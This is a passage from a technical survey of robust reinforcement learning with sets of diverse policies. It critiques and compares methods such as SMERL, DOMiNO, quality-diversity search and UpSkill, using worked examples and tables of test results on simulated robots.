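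Spacing the weights evenly can fail because very different weights may produce almost the same behaviour. In an example from PALM, the model was asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. It gave nearly identical answers with equal weights and with all the weight on safety, but a different answer with 70% of the weight on helpfulness.

### When the dynamics change as well

Successor features depend on the dynamics. If the warehouse floor becomes slippery, policy L may take longer to reach the red item, and its old feature totals are wrong. Nikulski and colleagues extend the method by also writing the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known features, with weights p. Their robust successor features form a matrix, and multiplying this matrix by p on one side and the reward weights w on the other gives an estimate of the return.

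This estimate is exact only if the dynamics match those for which the matrix was learned. Otherwise it uses the new dynamics for the first step and the old ones afterwards, which adds two terms to the bound on GPI's loss. The first is small if at least one prepared policy comes from similar dynamics. The second is small only if all of them do, because GPI may take its next action from any of them, including one whose estimate is badly wrong. Adding a policy to the set can therefore make the guarantee worse, which never happens when only the reward changes.

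Nikulski and colleagues trained their system on a three-by-four grid with two slip levels and two step penalties, then tested it on 620 combinations of slip level and step penalty. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method that models only changes in reward. The system received the true weights in every test. It is designed to perform well on average across environments, and the results don't establish a worst-case return.

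## Learning diverse solutions in a single training environment

Every method so far needs some description of the coming changes: a list of environments, a simulator with adjustable parameters, or features whose weights will vary. Kumar and colleagues have no such description. They train in a single environment M and can't sample the environments in which the robot will be tested. Their method, SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), learns several different ways to do the task well in M, so that if a change makes one fail, another may still work.

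Suppose the driver on the mountain roads can train only in M0, where every road is open. The tunnel (A) returns 10, the pass (B) 9 and the long road (C) 6. Ordinary training finds A and stops. If the driver also looks for a different route that returns at most one point less than A, he finds B. Together, A and B guarantee a return of at least 9 when either the tunnel or the pass is shut, even though he has never practised with a closed road.

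### How SMERL trains its members

A single neural network represents all the members. It is a latent-conditioned policy, which means that it takes an extra input z along with the state and behaves as a different policy for each value of z. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw z at random from a fixed list (five values in the main experiments) and run one episode with it.
2. Show the visited states to a second network, the discriminator, which learns to guess z from them. Its output q(z|s) is the probability it gives to the true z after seeing state s.
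3. Give each state a diversity reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing z.
4. Add up the task rewards of the episode. If the total R is within ε of the optimal return R*, train the policy on the task reward plus the diversity reward. Otherwise, train it on the task reward alone.

The reward for each step is therefore

r_SMERL(s, a) = r(s, a) + α · 1[ R ≥ R* − ε ] · ( log q(z|s) − log p(z) )

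where α is a fixed weight and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With five values of z, the diversity reward is log 5, or 1.61, when the discriminator is certain and right. It is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance, and negative when it does worse.

Kumar and colleagues set R* to the return reached by an ordinary agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm. They set ε to a tenth of that return and α to 10, after trying three values of ε and four of α on a simulated runner with a low obstacle in its path. They therefore used one perturbed environment to choose these settings, though the policies never trained in it.

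A tolerance of one-tenth of R* depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In M0 the tolerance is 1, so A and B qualify. If every return were 100 higher, the tolerance would be 11 and C would qualify too, even though the roads would be the same. In the runner's task the returns are negative, so the tolerance must be a tenth of the absolute value of R*. Otherwise the threshold would lie above R*.

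In theory, the condition applies to a member's expected return, but the algorithm checks only the return from the episode it has just run. A member whose expected return is too low can therefore still receive the bonus if its return in that episode happens to be high enough.

### What the bonus measures

The discriminator comes from *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), which learns skills without any task reward. The average diversity reward is a lower estimate of the mutual information between states and z,

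I(s; z) = H(z) − H(z|s)

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z beforehand and H(z|s) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing a state. Mutual information is 0 if every member visits the same states equally often, and log 5 if each state gives away which of five members is acting.

Kumar and colleagues aim to maximise I(τ; z), the mutual information between a whole trajectory τ and z. They replace it with the sum of I(s; z) over the steps, which they call a lower bound, but this sum can be far larger than I(τ; z). If two policies separate at once and never meet again, the sum over ten states is 10 log 2, while I(τ; z) is at most log 2. The average over the steps is a valid lower bound. For episodes of fixed length, the same policies maximise both the sum and the average, so the algorithm needs no correction.

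Members receive the bonus at every step, so those that separate early receive more of it in total than those that separate late. Two drivers who keep to different lanes from the start can score higher than two who share a lane and then take different roads.

### From the worst case to near-optimal policies

Kumar and colleagues derive their method from the max-min objective. The family is the one described earlier, which they call the MDP robustness set: the optimal policy of each environment M′ must return within ε of R* in M and produce the same trajectories in M and M′. Beside it they define a policy robustness set, which contains every deterministic policy that returns within ε of R* in M. Four propositions connect the two:

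1. For each environment in the family, the optimal policy is in the policy robustness set.
2. Each policy in the policy robustness set is optimal in some environment of the family.
3. The policy set S that solves the max-min objective over this family also solves the problem below, in which π̂ ranges over the policy robustness set. Whichever near-optimal policy someone names, some member should be likely to produce its trajectories.

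   max over S ( min over π̂ ( max over π ∈ S of the average of log p(τ|π) over trajectories τ of π̂ ) )

4. With enough values of z, this problem has the same solution as maximising I(τ; z) while every member stays within ε of R*.

Proposition 1 follows directly from the first condition. For Proposition 2, Kumar and colleagues alter the dynamics to make the chosen policy optimal, but their short proof doesn't check that its trajectories stay the same. It is simpler to change only the reward. For any near-optimal deterministic policy π, a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action π would take, and 0 otherwise, makes π optimal. The dynamics don't change, so π's trajectories don't either, and its return in M is within ε of R* by assumption.

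Proposition 3 fails as stated. Let M′ have the dynamics of M and a reward of −C at every step. All policies are then optimal in M′, including the one that is optimal in M, so M′ belongs to the family. (If the definition requires a single optimal policy, a tiny extra reward for following the policy that is optimal in M makes it the only optimal one.) Every policy set returns −C/(1 − γ) in M′. Since C can be arbitrarily large, no set has a finite worst-case return, and the max-min objective ranks all sets equally. Limiting rewards to a fixed range doesn't fix this, because the family then includes an environment that gives the lowest possible reward at every step.

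The argument does work for regret, because every policy has zero regret in M′. By the first two propositions, a set has zero regret throughout the family exactly when it reproduces the behaviour of every near-optimal deterministic policy. If it omits the behaviour of one such policy π, it has positive regret in the environment that rewards imitating π. Rewards do need a bound when the objective is regret, because multiplying them all by a thousand multiplies the regret by a thousand.

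Proposition 4 assumes deterministic dynamics and at least one value of z for every near-optimal policy. If the policies in the set are also deterministic, its conclusion follows by counting, because mutual information is highest when the values of z are spread as evenly as possible over the near-optimal trajectories, which leaves none out. But there may be a great many near-optimal trajectories. A ten-by-ten grid has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, and a walking robot with five values of z has infinitely many near-optimal gaits. Kumar and colleagues concede that with too few values of z, one would need a measure of distance between trajectories to decide which policies to keep.

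Without such a measure, the objective doesn't distinguish useful pairs from useless ones. Suppose ε is 4, so that all three roads qualify and the family includes M3, where the tunnel and the pass are both shut. If z has two values, every pair in this table has the same mutual information.

| Members | I(τ; z) | Worst-case return, M0 to M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | log 2 | 0 | 6 |
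| A and C | log 2 | 6 | 3 |
| B and C | log 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Left and right lane of the tunnel | log 2 | 0 | 9 |

Lowering ε to 1 removes C but not the pair of lanes.

The requirement of identical trajectories is also strict, because a policy produces the same trajectories in two environments only if their transition probabilities agree at every state and action it uses. The perturbation can therefore affect only transitions that the new optimal policy avoids. This allows for detours, and also for a dead motor if the robot can do nearly as well without sending commands to that motor.

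A heavier body, a more slippery floor or a push on a joint usually fails the requirement. Kumar and colleagues state that small forces fit their definition, but even a small force changes the next state. They expect SMERL to suit local changes, such as a few new obstacles, and their theory is about those changes. If a varied set of policies also works with heavier limbs, there must be another explanation, perhaps that one gait happens to have a wider safety margin.

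### Which skills maximise mutual information

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out which policies maximise I(s; z) when there is no task reward. It describes a policy by its state distribution, the share of discounted time the policy spends in each state. For any reward that depends only on the state, these shares work like successor features. The achievable distributions form a convex polytope. Each such reward has an optimal policy at some corner, and every corner is optimal for at least one of these rewards.

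Mutual information can be written as an average distance,

I(s; z) = average over z of KL( ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s) )

where ρ(s|z) is the state distribution of one skill, ρ(s) is the average over all skills, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Maximising it drives the skills outwards to corners that are all equally far from the average. A corner nearer the average gets no skill.

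Suppose a cleaning robot has three extreme policies, and every other policy's distribution is an average of theirs.

| Policy | Kitchen | Hall | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen policy | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Hall policy | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Cellar policy | 35% | 35% | 30% |

Using the kitchen and hall policies equally often gives a mutual information of 0.31. The cellar policy's divergence from their average is only 0.15, so giving it any probability would lower the total. Adding a third value of z doesn't help, because with three equally likely values, a second copy of the kitchen policy gives 0.28, while the cellar policy gives 0.24. The robot therefore never learns the policy it needs when only the cellar is dirty.

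Eysenbach and colleagues prove that maximising mutual information yields at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states, unless an unusual number of the polytope's corners lie at exactly the same distance from the average distribution. Each skill adds an equation, and there are only |S| unknowns: the |S| − 1 free coordinates of the average distribution and the common distance. The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions, so in general the learned skills omit most of the optimal policies, however many values z has.

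The positive result from Eysenbach and colleagues is that the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information is the best starting point for adapting to a reward chosen by an opponent. The learner starts from some state distribution, the opponent picks the reward, and the learner then moves to a new distribution. Its loss is the remaining regret plus the divergence of the new distribution from the old. The learner can always move straight to the optimal policy, which lies at a corner of the set of achievable distributions. Its loss therefore never needs to exceed the divergence of the farthest corner from its starting point, and a suitable reward can force a loss that large. The average distribution is the best starting point because it minimises this divergence. But the theorem assumes that the learner can move between state distributions without exploring, which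 Eysenbach and colleagues admit is unrealistic. It also does not cover picking the best skill and using it unchanged.

Their analysis covers only changed rewards and has no near-optimality constraint. Adding one removes the part of the polytope below the threshold and creates new corners along the cut, some of which are randomised policies. In M0 with ε = 1, a driver who takes the tunnel three times in four and the long road otherwise averages exactly 9. This policy is a corner, so a member of the set could end up there. SMERL's check on each episode discourages this policy, because a trip along the long road earns no bonus.

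In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) do consider picking the best skill. They assume finitely many states and draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the variance in every state equals the number of states, the average return of the best skill is at least about half the mutual information. For the kitchen and hall policies, this lower bound is 0.15 and the actual average return of the best skill is 0.68, while any single policy averages zero.

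The bound concerns average returns and doesn't rank sets. In one of their examples, two sharply separated skills have more mutual information than three blurred ones but a lower average return. No such bound exists for continuous states. A discriminator might learn to distinguish gaits that differ by a millimetre in foot height, and mutual information can grow without limit while every skill earns almost the same under any smooth reward. The two tunnel lanes are a small example of this.

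### Measuring distance instead of distinguishability

*Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) also argues that mutual information only encourages skills that a discriminator can tell apart. It describes METRA, a remedy by Park and colleagues that uses the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another, so nearby states count as nearly the same. METRA learns a map φ from states to vectors and rewards skill z by (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, which is large when a step from s to s′ goes far in the direction z. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He and colleagues showed in 2025 that repeatedly maximising a related objective can find the corners of the polytope. A designer who can prepare only k policies would still have to choose among those corners.

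Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, combine a distance with a near-optimality constraint. Their method, DOMiNO, describes each member i by its expected features ψᵢ, such as the average positions and velocities of a robot's joints. It looks for n policies that maximise

½ Σᵢ ( min over j ≠ i of ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² )

while each earns at least a fraction α of the optimal return, for instance 0.9. (Here α is a threshold, not the weight it was in SMERL.) The minimum picks out each member's nearest neighbour, so a set can't score well by putting half its members in one place and half in another.

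DOMiNO trains the members by using the gradient of this objective as a reward. Member i receives φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ) for taking action a in state s, where φ gives the features of that step and j is the nearest neighbour. Suppose the features record whether the driver is in the tunnel, on the pass or on the long road. One member spends all its time in the tunnel, and its neighbour spends 90% there and 10% on the pass. The neighbour receives a reward of −0.1 for each step in the tunnel and 0.1 for each step on the pass, and both rewards grow in magnitude as it shifts towards the pass. If both members behaved alike, the reward would be zero, so training depends on some initial difference.

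A variant multiplies the reward by 1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is a target distance. This pushes members apart when they are closer than ℓ₀ and pulls them together when they are farther apart.

DOMiNO gradually adjusts each member's balance between task reward and diversity reward during training, rather than using a switch. It does this with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while a constraint is violated and falls while it holds. If a member's return is below the threshold, the task reward gains weight. One member trains on the task reward alone, and its return serves as the estimate of the optimal return. DOMiNO has one fewer setting to tune than SMERL, which needs a fixed weight for the diversity bonus as well as a threshold. But DOMiNO's threshold is also a share of the optimal return, and *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes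 that this rule assumes the optimal return is positive. The earlier method in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) has a similar constraint and rewards members for having weakly correlated successor features.

How robust the set is then depends on the features. The three road features are identical for the two tunnel lanes, so DOMiNO gains no diversity by learning both. Map coordinates would separate the lanes slightly, but they would also make two distant roads look very different even if the same snowfall always closes both. Good features place policies that fail together close to each other. Choosing such features requires some knowledge of future changes, which a designer with a single training environment lacks.

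Quality-diversity search, an older approach from evolutionary computation, also requires the designer to choose such features. In MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), the designer picks a few measures of behaviour, such as how often each foot touches the ground, and divides their ranges into cells. The algorithm takes a stored policy, alters its parameters at random and runs the result. It stores the new policy in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower return. Novelty search with local competition (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) favours policies whose behaviour is far from that of their nearest neighbours, and policies that outperform those neighbours, without using fixed cells.

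Neither algorithm requires members to be near-optimal. A cell keeps its best policy however poor that policy is, which may help if a severe change makes every good policy useless. The archive can hold thousands of policies, so a designer with a small k must select from it. Without test environments, there is no table of returns to guide that selection.

### Finding different solutions in the first place

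A diversity reward can only reinforce differences that have already appeared during training. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) argue in *Trajectory First* that this is why DOMiNO often finds too little variety in robot manipulation. To push a cube in a new way, a robot may have to touch it on a different side, and small random changes to its actions rarely bring it to that side.

Their remedy has two stages. An evolutionary algorithm first searches for a varied set of whole movements with near-optimal returns. It represents each movement as a smooth curve with a few control points, so moving one point can change the entire path. The robot then learns policies that imitate these movements but can also react to what happens. Half of each training batch comes from the stored movements, to keep the policies from drifting back to a single solution.

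Braun and colleagues also change how DOMiNO estimates the optimal return, because a fluctuating estimate makes the threshold unstable. They use the highest value any member has reached so far in training. This estimate never falls, which steadies the threshold, but a single chance overestimate can leave the threshold permanently too high.

*One Solution is Not All You Need* gives a diversity bonus only when the return is near-optimal, whereas *Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires only success. The latter's method, DRIVE, fine-tunes large robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. It runs the policy several times from the same starting conditions and compares the runs with a measure that tolerates differences in speed. Only successful runs earn a bonus for being unlike the others. The variety is all within one randomised policy, with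 no latent variable z to select a solution, so a user can't choose a particular one when the usual one stops working.

DRIVE's novelty bonus can make a less reliable solution score higher than a more reliable one, although Li and colleagues present a proof that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof relies on a known theorem about rewards that are differences in a "potential" between successive states. In tasks that end, the theorem holds only if the potential is zero at the end of every run, but DRIVE's final potential is the novelty bonus. Suppose success is worth 1 and the bonus is at most 0.1. A method that succeeds 85% of the time and earns the full bonus with each success scores 0.935, while a common method that succeeds 90% of the time and earns no bonus scores 0.9. If the bonus has a small weight, the loss of reliability is also small.

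Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, bring the latent-conditioned policy to language models. The prompt begins with a strategy number z, and the model earns a reward for a correct answer plus a mutual-information bonus,

Σₜ log [ p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens) / p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ]

where x is the problem and yₜ is the t-th token (word or piece of a word) of the answer. The denominator averages the model's probabilities over all the strategies. The model can calculate both probabilities itself, so it needs no discriminator. UpSkill is meant to improve pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem this corresponds to the innermost maximum of the set objective, but the method aims at a good average over problems and has no worst case.

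Different strategies can help even if they are no better on average. If a model solves a problem half the time, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability 75%. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, at least one of the two succeeds with probability 91%. Shah and colleagues prove that the share of failures removed in this way lies between two increasing functions of the mutual information. The proof assumes that the strategies together reproduce the original model's distribution of answers, and that a strategy whose answers differ more from the original model's also differs more in its chance of success. Strategies that reword the same wrong solution violate the second assumption but still receive the bonus, because UpSkill gives it for wrong answers too.

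## What tests of diverse policy sets have found

A diversity bonus makes the policies in a set behave differently, but a single change in conditions may still make them all fail. Researchers have mostly tested diverse sets on simulated robots, which train under normal conditions and then face an obstacle, a push or a broken motor. When the change is moderate, a diverse set usually outperforms a single policy trained in the ordinary way. There is much less evidence that it improves worst-case performance.

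### SMERL on three simulated robots

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to reach a given point, while Walker (two legs) and Hopper (one leg) had to move forward at a given speed. After training, each robot faced obstacles of various heights, brief forces of various strengths on one joint, and motor failures of various durations.

In each perturbed environment, each of SMERL's five policies ran for one trial episode, and the one that did best then ran for five more. The published curves average three training runs.

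The main comparisons were with four baselines:

- one policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm underlying SMERL
- five SAC policies in one network, with no diversity reward
- SAC+DIAYN, which always adds the diversity reward to the task reward, without SMERL's switch
- RARL, which trains one policy against an adversary.

SMERL did at least as well as both SAC baselines in all nine combinations of robot and perturbation, and its return fell more slowly than theirs as the perturbations grew. At the largest perturbations, every method failed on most of the tests.

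Five-policy SAC is the fair comparison because it also had five trials and kept its best policy, whereas RARL and one-policy SAC each had only one policy. Several attempts seem to help on their own, since five-policy SAC outperformed one-policy SAC in eight of the nine combinations. RARL beat one-policy SAC against forces and motor failures but did worse against obstacles, perhaps because its adversary could only push the robot.

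SAC+DIAYN did better than SMERL when Walker's motors failed, and somewhat better when Walker faced an obstacle. In the other tests, it did as well as SMERL or worse, so SMERL's method of withholding the diversity reward until a policy is nearly optimal usually helps, but not always.

Small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference. The shaded bands extend half a standard deviation either side of the mean, while a 95% confidence interval from three runs would extend about two and a half standard deviations.

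### Five policies at six forces

Kumar and colleagues also published each member's return at six forces on HalfCheetah, from one training run. Returns are negative because the robot loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal.

| Force | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 | 5 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 | 5 |
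| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 | 1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 | 3 |
| 700 | −1,046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1,758.8 | −913.9 | 3 |
| 900 | −1,249.3 | −1,238.3 | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 | 2 |

They correctly conclude that no member is best everywhere, so a set provides alternatives when one policy does badly. But the set value over these six forces is −1,238.3, the same as member 2's worst case alone, so the other four members don't improve the worst case.

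All five fail almost completely under the strongest force. The goal is three units away and an episode lasts 500 steps, so a robot that never left the start would score about −1,500. As with the snowstorm on the mountain roads, worst-case return is then a poor measure of performance in the other conditions.

Regret would be more informative, but nobody has computed the optimal return at each force, so we can use the shortfall from the best of the five members instead. Member 3 is the best single choice by this measure, with a shortfall of up to 186.8. Members 1 and 3 together fall short by at most 14.0, and adding member 5 reduces this to 11.0. Adding member 2 as well reduces it to zero, so member 4 is never needed. As in the exact calculations with KAPS, most of the improvement comes from adding a second policy.

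Similar figures exist for obstacles and for the other two robots, again from one training run and six levels of each perturbation. The last two columns of the next table may describe different members.

| Robot and perturbation | Set value | Best worst case of one member | Smallest maximum shortfall of one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, obstacle | −74.3 | −74.3 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah, force | −1,238.3 | −1,238.3 | 186.8 |
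| Walker, obstacle | 479.3 | 462.1 | 65.1 |
| Walker, force | 122.2 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Hopper, obstacle | 557.4 | 556.7 | 26.9 |
| Hopper, force | 630.0 | 629.7 | 41.4 |

The set raises the worst case substantially only for Walker under force, and even there 122.2 is far below the 894.2 that its best member earns undisturbed. A policy trained specifically for the worst case might beat all five members, so the set's gain over the single-policy robust value could be even smaller.

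However, this calculation relies on hindsight to identify the best single member. A designer who hadn't seen the tests would probably keep the member with the highest training return. For Hopper, that is member 1, whose return falls to 191.0 under the strongest force in the table, while the set's return never falls below 630.0. The set can therefore protect a designer from keeping the wrong policy.

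The way the tests are designed also makes a worst-case benefit hard to find. Each test varies the strength of one perturbation. If every member does worst at the greatest strength, the whole set has the same worst case as the member that does best there. On the mountain roads, two policies beat one because closing the tunnel and closing the pass required different routes. Combining the obstacle and force tests for Hopper raises the set's advantage only to 4.9. A better test might disable the left leg in one environment and the right leg in another.

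### More policies or different ones?

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether the number of policies in a set matters more than their diversity, in which case a designer could just train several in the ordinary way. They evaluated DOMiNO on a simulated walker that had learned to stand or walk, using five kinds of perturbation, including a recurring failure of two joints. Each of the ten policies in a set ran for ten trial episodes in the changed environment, and the best then ran for 40 more. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

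DOMiNO matched an ordinary single policy under small perturbations. Under large ones, the returns of both fell, but DOMiNO earned 1.5 to 2 times as much. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did about as well as one, apparently because they had all learned the same behaviour. This is the clearest evidence that the policies in a set need to differ. In another study, five SAC policies did better than one, which doesn't fit this result well, but the two studies used different algorithms and simulators.

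In the same experiments, Zahavy and colleagues combined SMERL's switch with DOMiNO's measure of diversity, which required them to choose a weight for the diversity reward. A weight of 0.5 looked best in training, but the switch then had difficulty matching DOMiNO across the perturbations. With a weight of 1 it did about as well as DOMiNO, but this was apparent only in the perturbed tests. DOMiNO has no such weight to tune, which is an advantage if the designer has no perturbed environment for tuning.

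In a further test, a different two-legged walker was trained on flat ground and then tested with stumps, pits, stairs or random changes to its leg size. DOMiNO performed better with altered legs than the policy without diversity. It also helped with stumps and pits, though returns still fell sharply, and it made little difference on stairs.

### How close to optimal should the members be?

The HalfCheetah table suggests that requiring every member's training return to be near the best, as SMERL and DOMiNO do, can exclude useful policies. With a tolerance of a tenth of member 5's return, members 1, 2 and 3 would have failed this requirement, yet they are the best members at the four strongest forces.

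*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) supports this suspicion for severe changes, in a larger comparison of four reinforcement-learning methods with four quality-diversity methods. The reinforcement-learning methods were two versions of SMERL and two methods that simply add the rewards. The quality-diversity methods included MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites, which also uses gradients to improve the policies. Every method trained for two hours on the same kind of graphics processor, with five training runs. The tests then varied gravity and the strength of one leg, at 20 levels each, for three simulated robots.

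SMERL did better than methods that add the rewards when perturbations were small. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it led by more than 20% when a leg's strength changed by less than a quarter. When the leg lost more than 60% of its strength, one of those methods did better than SMERL.

The gradient-based quality-diversity methods matched the reinforcement-learning methods when the change was below 50%, and were more robust to large changes. With gravity at a quarter of normal, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its return, while the reinforcement-learning methods lost at least 60%. A quality-diversity method had the best return in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases.

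However, a quality-diversity repertoire could hold about a thousand skills, while the reinforcement-learning methods learned five each. The test ran every skill 100 times in each changed environment before choosing one, so a full repertoire needed roughly 100,000 episodes and five skills needed 500. Training time was equal, but SMERL took about 10 million simulated steps and MAP-Elites took 1.6 billion. The comparison is therefore most relevant to designers with a fast simulator and almost unlimited trials, and is weak evidence about which method finds the best five policies.

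Percentage losses can also mislead when methods start from different returns. On Ant, MAP-Elites lost at most 20% of its return over the whole range of gravity, while most other methods lost at least 70% in the most extreme conditions. But MAP-Elites started from 425 and SMERL from as much as 1,710, so a 20% loss would leave MAP-Elites with 340, while a 70% loss would leave SMERL with as much as 513.

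Tests on a damaged four-legged robot suggest the opposite. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) introduced URSA, which stores 4,096 skills and doesn't require them to be nearly optimal. The paper compared URSA with DOMiNiC, which learns eight nearly optimal policies, and with an ordinary single policy. URSA had the highest return in five of nine simulated damage scenarios. With a damaged upper-leg joint, it beat both alternatives even when it could try only a few skills. But when a whole leg failed, DOMiNiC's nearly optimal policies did better.

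Grillotti and colleagues attribute some of URSA's weaker results to the single network it uses for all its skills, which can give many of them similar gaits that depend on the same legs. A large collection can therefore contain few real alternatives. On the physical robot, URSA did best in three of five damage scenarios, but those results come from only two training runs.

Together, the results don't justify a general rule about how close to optimal the policies in a set should be. A strict tolerance protects performance under mild changes. Under severe changes, a policy further from optimal may be the only one that still works, but relaxing the tolerance doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

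### Different winners on different tasks

The best method also depends on the task. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* presents QDAC, whose policy takes as input a target behaviour, such as how often each foot should touch the ground. The paper compares two versions of QDAC with SMERL, DOMiNO and several evolutionary methods over ten training runs.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Humanoid jumping hurdles | The version of QDAC with a learned world model did best |
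| Humanoid with a failing knee motor | PPGA, an evolutionary method, did best |
| Ant under changed gravity | PPGA and DOMiNO finished slightly ahead of the better version of QDAC |
| Walker under changed friction | PPGA and DCG-ME, another evolutionary method, finished slightly ahead of QDAC |
| Ant getting round a wall | QDAC did best |

The first four tasks allowed no retraining. In the wall task, a second policy learned to switch between skills, so that result doesn't measure how good the best single member is. QDAC's most impressive result was a humanoid score of more than 5,000 with the left knee motor dead, though it didn't win that task. Each task supplied the features that distinguish behaviours, so a designer would have to choose them well to get similar results.

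### What the tests leave out

In all five of these studies, the researchers tested a method of their own. Chalumeau and colleagues did not develop SMERL, so their study is an outside test of it. But they introduced one of the quality-diversity methods they compared, and a co-author, Antoine Cully, had helped develop others.

| Tests | New method | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | SMERL | 3 |
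| Zahavy and colleagues | DOMiNO | 20 |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | PGA-AURORA | 5 |
| *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* | QDAC | 10 |
| Grillotti and colleagues | URSA | 5 in simulation, 2 on the robot |

In every study, the researchers chose the kinds of perturbation in advance and did not search for the worst one. An adversary could push a different joint, push at a worse moment, or combine a push with an obstacle. When Andam and colleagues searched widely for attacks, the highest-scoring of six robust policies collapsed, which suggests how much such a search can matter. Nobody has run a comparable search on diverse policy sets, so their true worst-case performance may be much lower than the published results.

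Some tests also leave out severe cases deliberately. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) reports a test in which one joint in a robot's leg stopped responding. The four behaviour modes succeeded in 98%, 92%, 79% and 2% of runs, so being able to choose a mode was clearly valuable. But the test excluded stronger changes, such as blocking the second joint, because they made the robot fall immediately and left no diversity to study. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of diversity, but it means the test can't establish a worst case.

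Averaging can also hide a set's worst case. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns single policies, defines "robust return" as the average return under perturbations not used in training. Tests of policy sets usually plot a separate result for each strength of perturbation, which is better, but most average over training runs first. Suppose one run produces a set that scores 0 against tall obstacles and 100 against strong forces, and a second run produces the reverse. The average is 50 against both, although each set has a worst case of 0. Researchers should find the worst case of each trained set first, then report how these values vary between runs.

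Kumar and colleagues tuned SAC+DIAYN and RARL on the same HalfCheetah obstacle as SMERL, so those comparisons are fairly even. SMERL's settings also worked on the other two robots. But a designer who can't anticipate the changes has no such obstacle to tune on, and the DOMiNO experiments suggest that SMERL could lose a good part of its advantage without one.

None of the five studies compares a diverse set with a single policy trained on randomised environments or with one that uses memory to adapt during the run, even though most of the tests took place in simulators where changing the friction or disabling a motor is easy.

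## Choosing a member once the environment is fixed

The set value assumes that the best member is in use from the first run. There are three ways to choose it. People can identify the environment beforehand and look up the right member, they can try the members and compare the results, or a selector can learn during deployment which member suits which conditions. Each method makes mistakes, which reduce the benefit of preparing a set.

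Lutz and colleagues assume that an assessment just before the mission identifies the environment correctly. An assessment that is sometimes wrong can still be good enough. Suppose the driver on the mountain roads has prepared the tunnel (A) and the pass (B), and the road report names the wrong road as closed with probability e. When the tunnel is shut, he can expect 9(1 − e). If e is less than 1/3, this is more than the 6 he would get from the long road (C).

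Ge and colleagues suggest other ways for people to choose a member. A chatbot could show answers from several members and let the user pick one. An engineer could compare a description of the new task with descriptions of the tasks on which each member did well.

### One trial for each member

SMERL, the method of Kumar and colleagues, runs each member for one episode and keeps the member with the highest return. Returns vary from episode to episode, so this rule may not pick the best member.

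Suppose two members have true returns of 100 and 90, and the returns of single episodes are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 20. The difference between one episode of each has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28.3, so the worse member scores higher about 36% of the time. Averaging over n episodes each reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 28.3/√n. It takes about 22 episodes each to reduce the chance that the worse member scores higher to 5%.

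Those 44 trials are often not worth running. Half of them use the worse member, which loses 220 in total. Compared with one trial of each member, they reduce the expected loss in each later run from 3.6 to 0.5, so they lower the total expected loss only if the environment lasts for more than about 62 runs, including the trials.

Mistakes are also most likely when the two members' returns are close, so choosing the wrong one loses little. If the gap between them were 100 instead of 10, a single trial of each would almost always identify the better one. The expected loss is largest for a gap of about 21, when it is only 4.8 per run. The returns of SMERL's members on HalfCheetah differed by at most 24 under a force of 100, but by as much as 1,016 under a force of 300.

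A larger set makes it more likely that the wrong member is chosen. If one member has a true return of 100 and all the others have 90, testing each member once fails to identify the best one 36% of the time with two members, 67% with five and 80% with ten.

### Charging for the trials

A larger set can thus have a higher set value and still be harder to use well. To weigh these effects against each other, we can include the trials in the objective. Suppose the environment stays the same for H runs. A selection rule ρ chooses the member πₜ for run t from the results so far. T of the runs are trials, and each trial has an extra cost c, for example for supervision or repairs. The designer then looks for the set and the rule that attain

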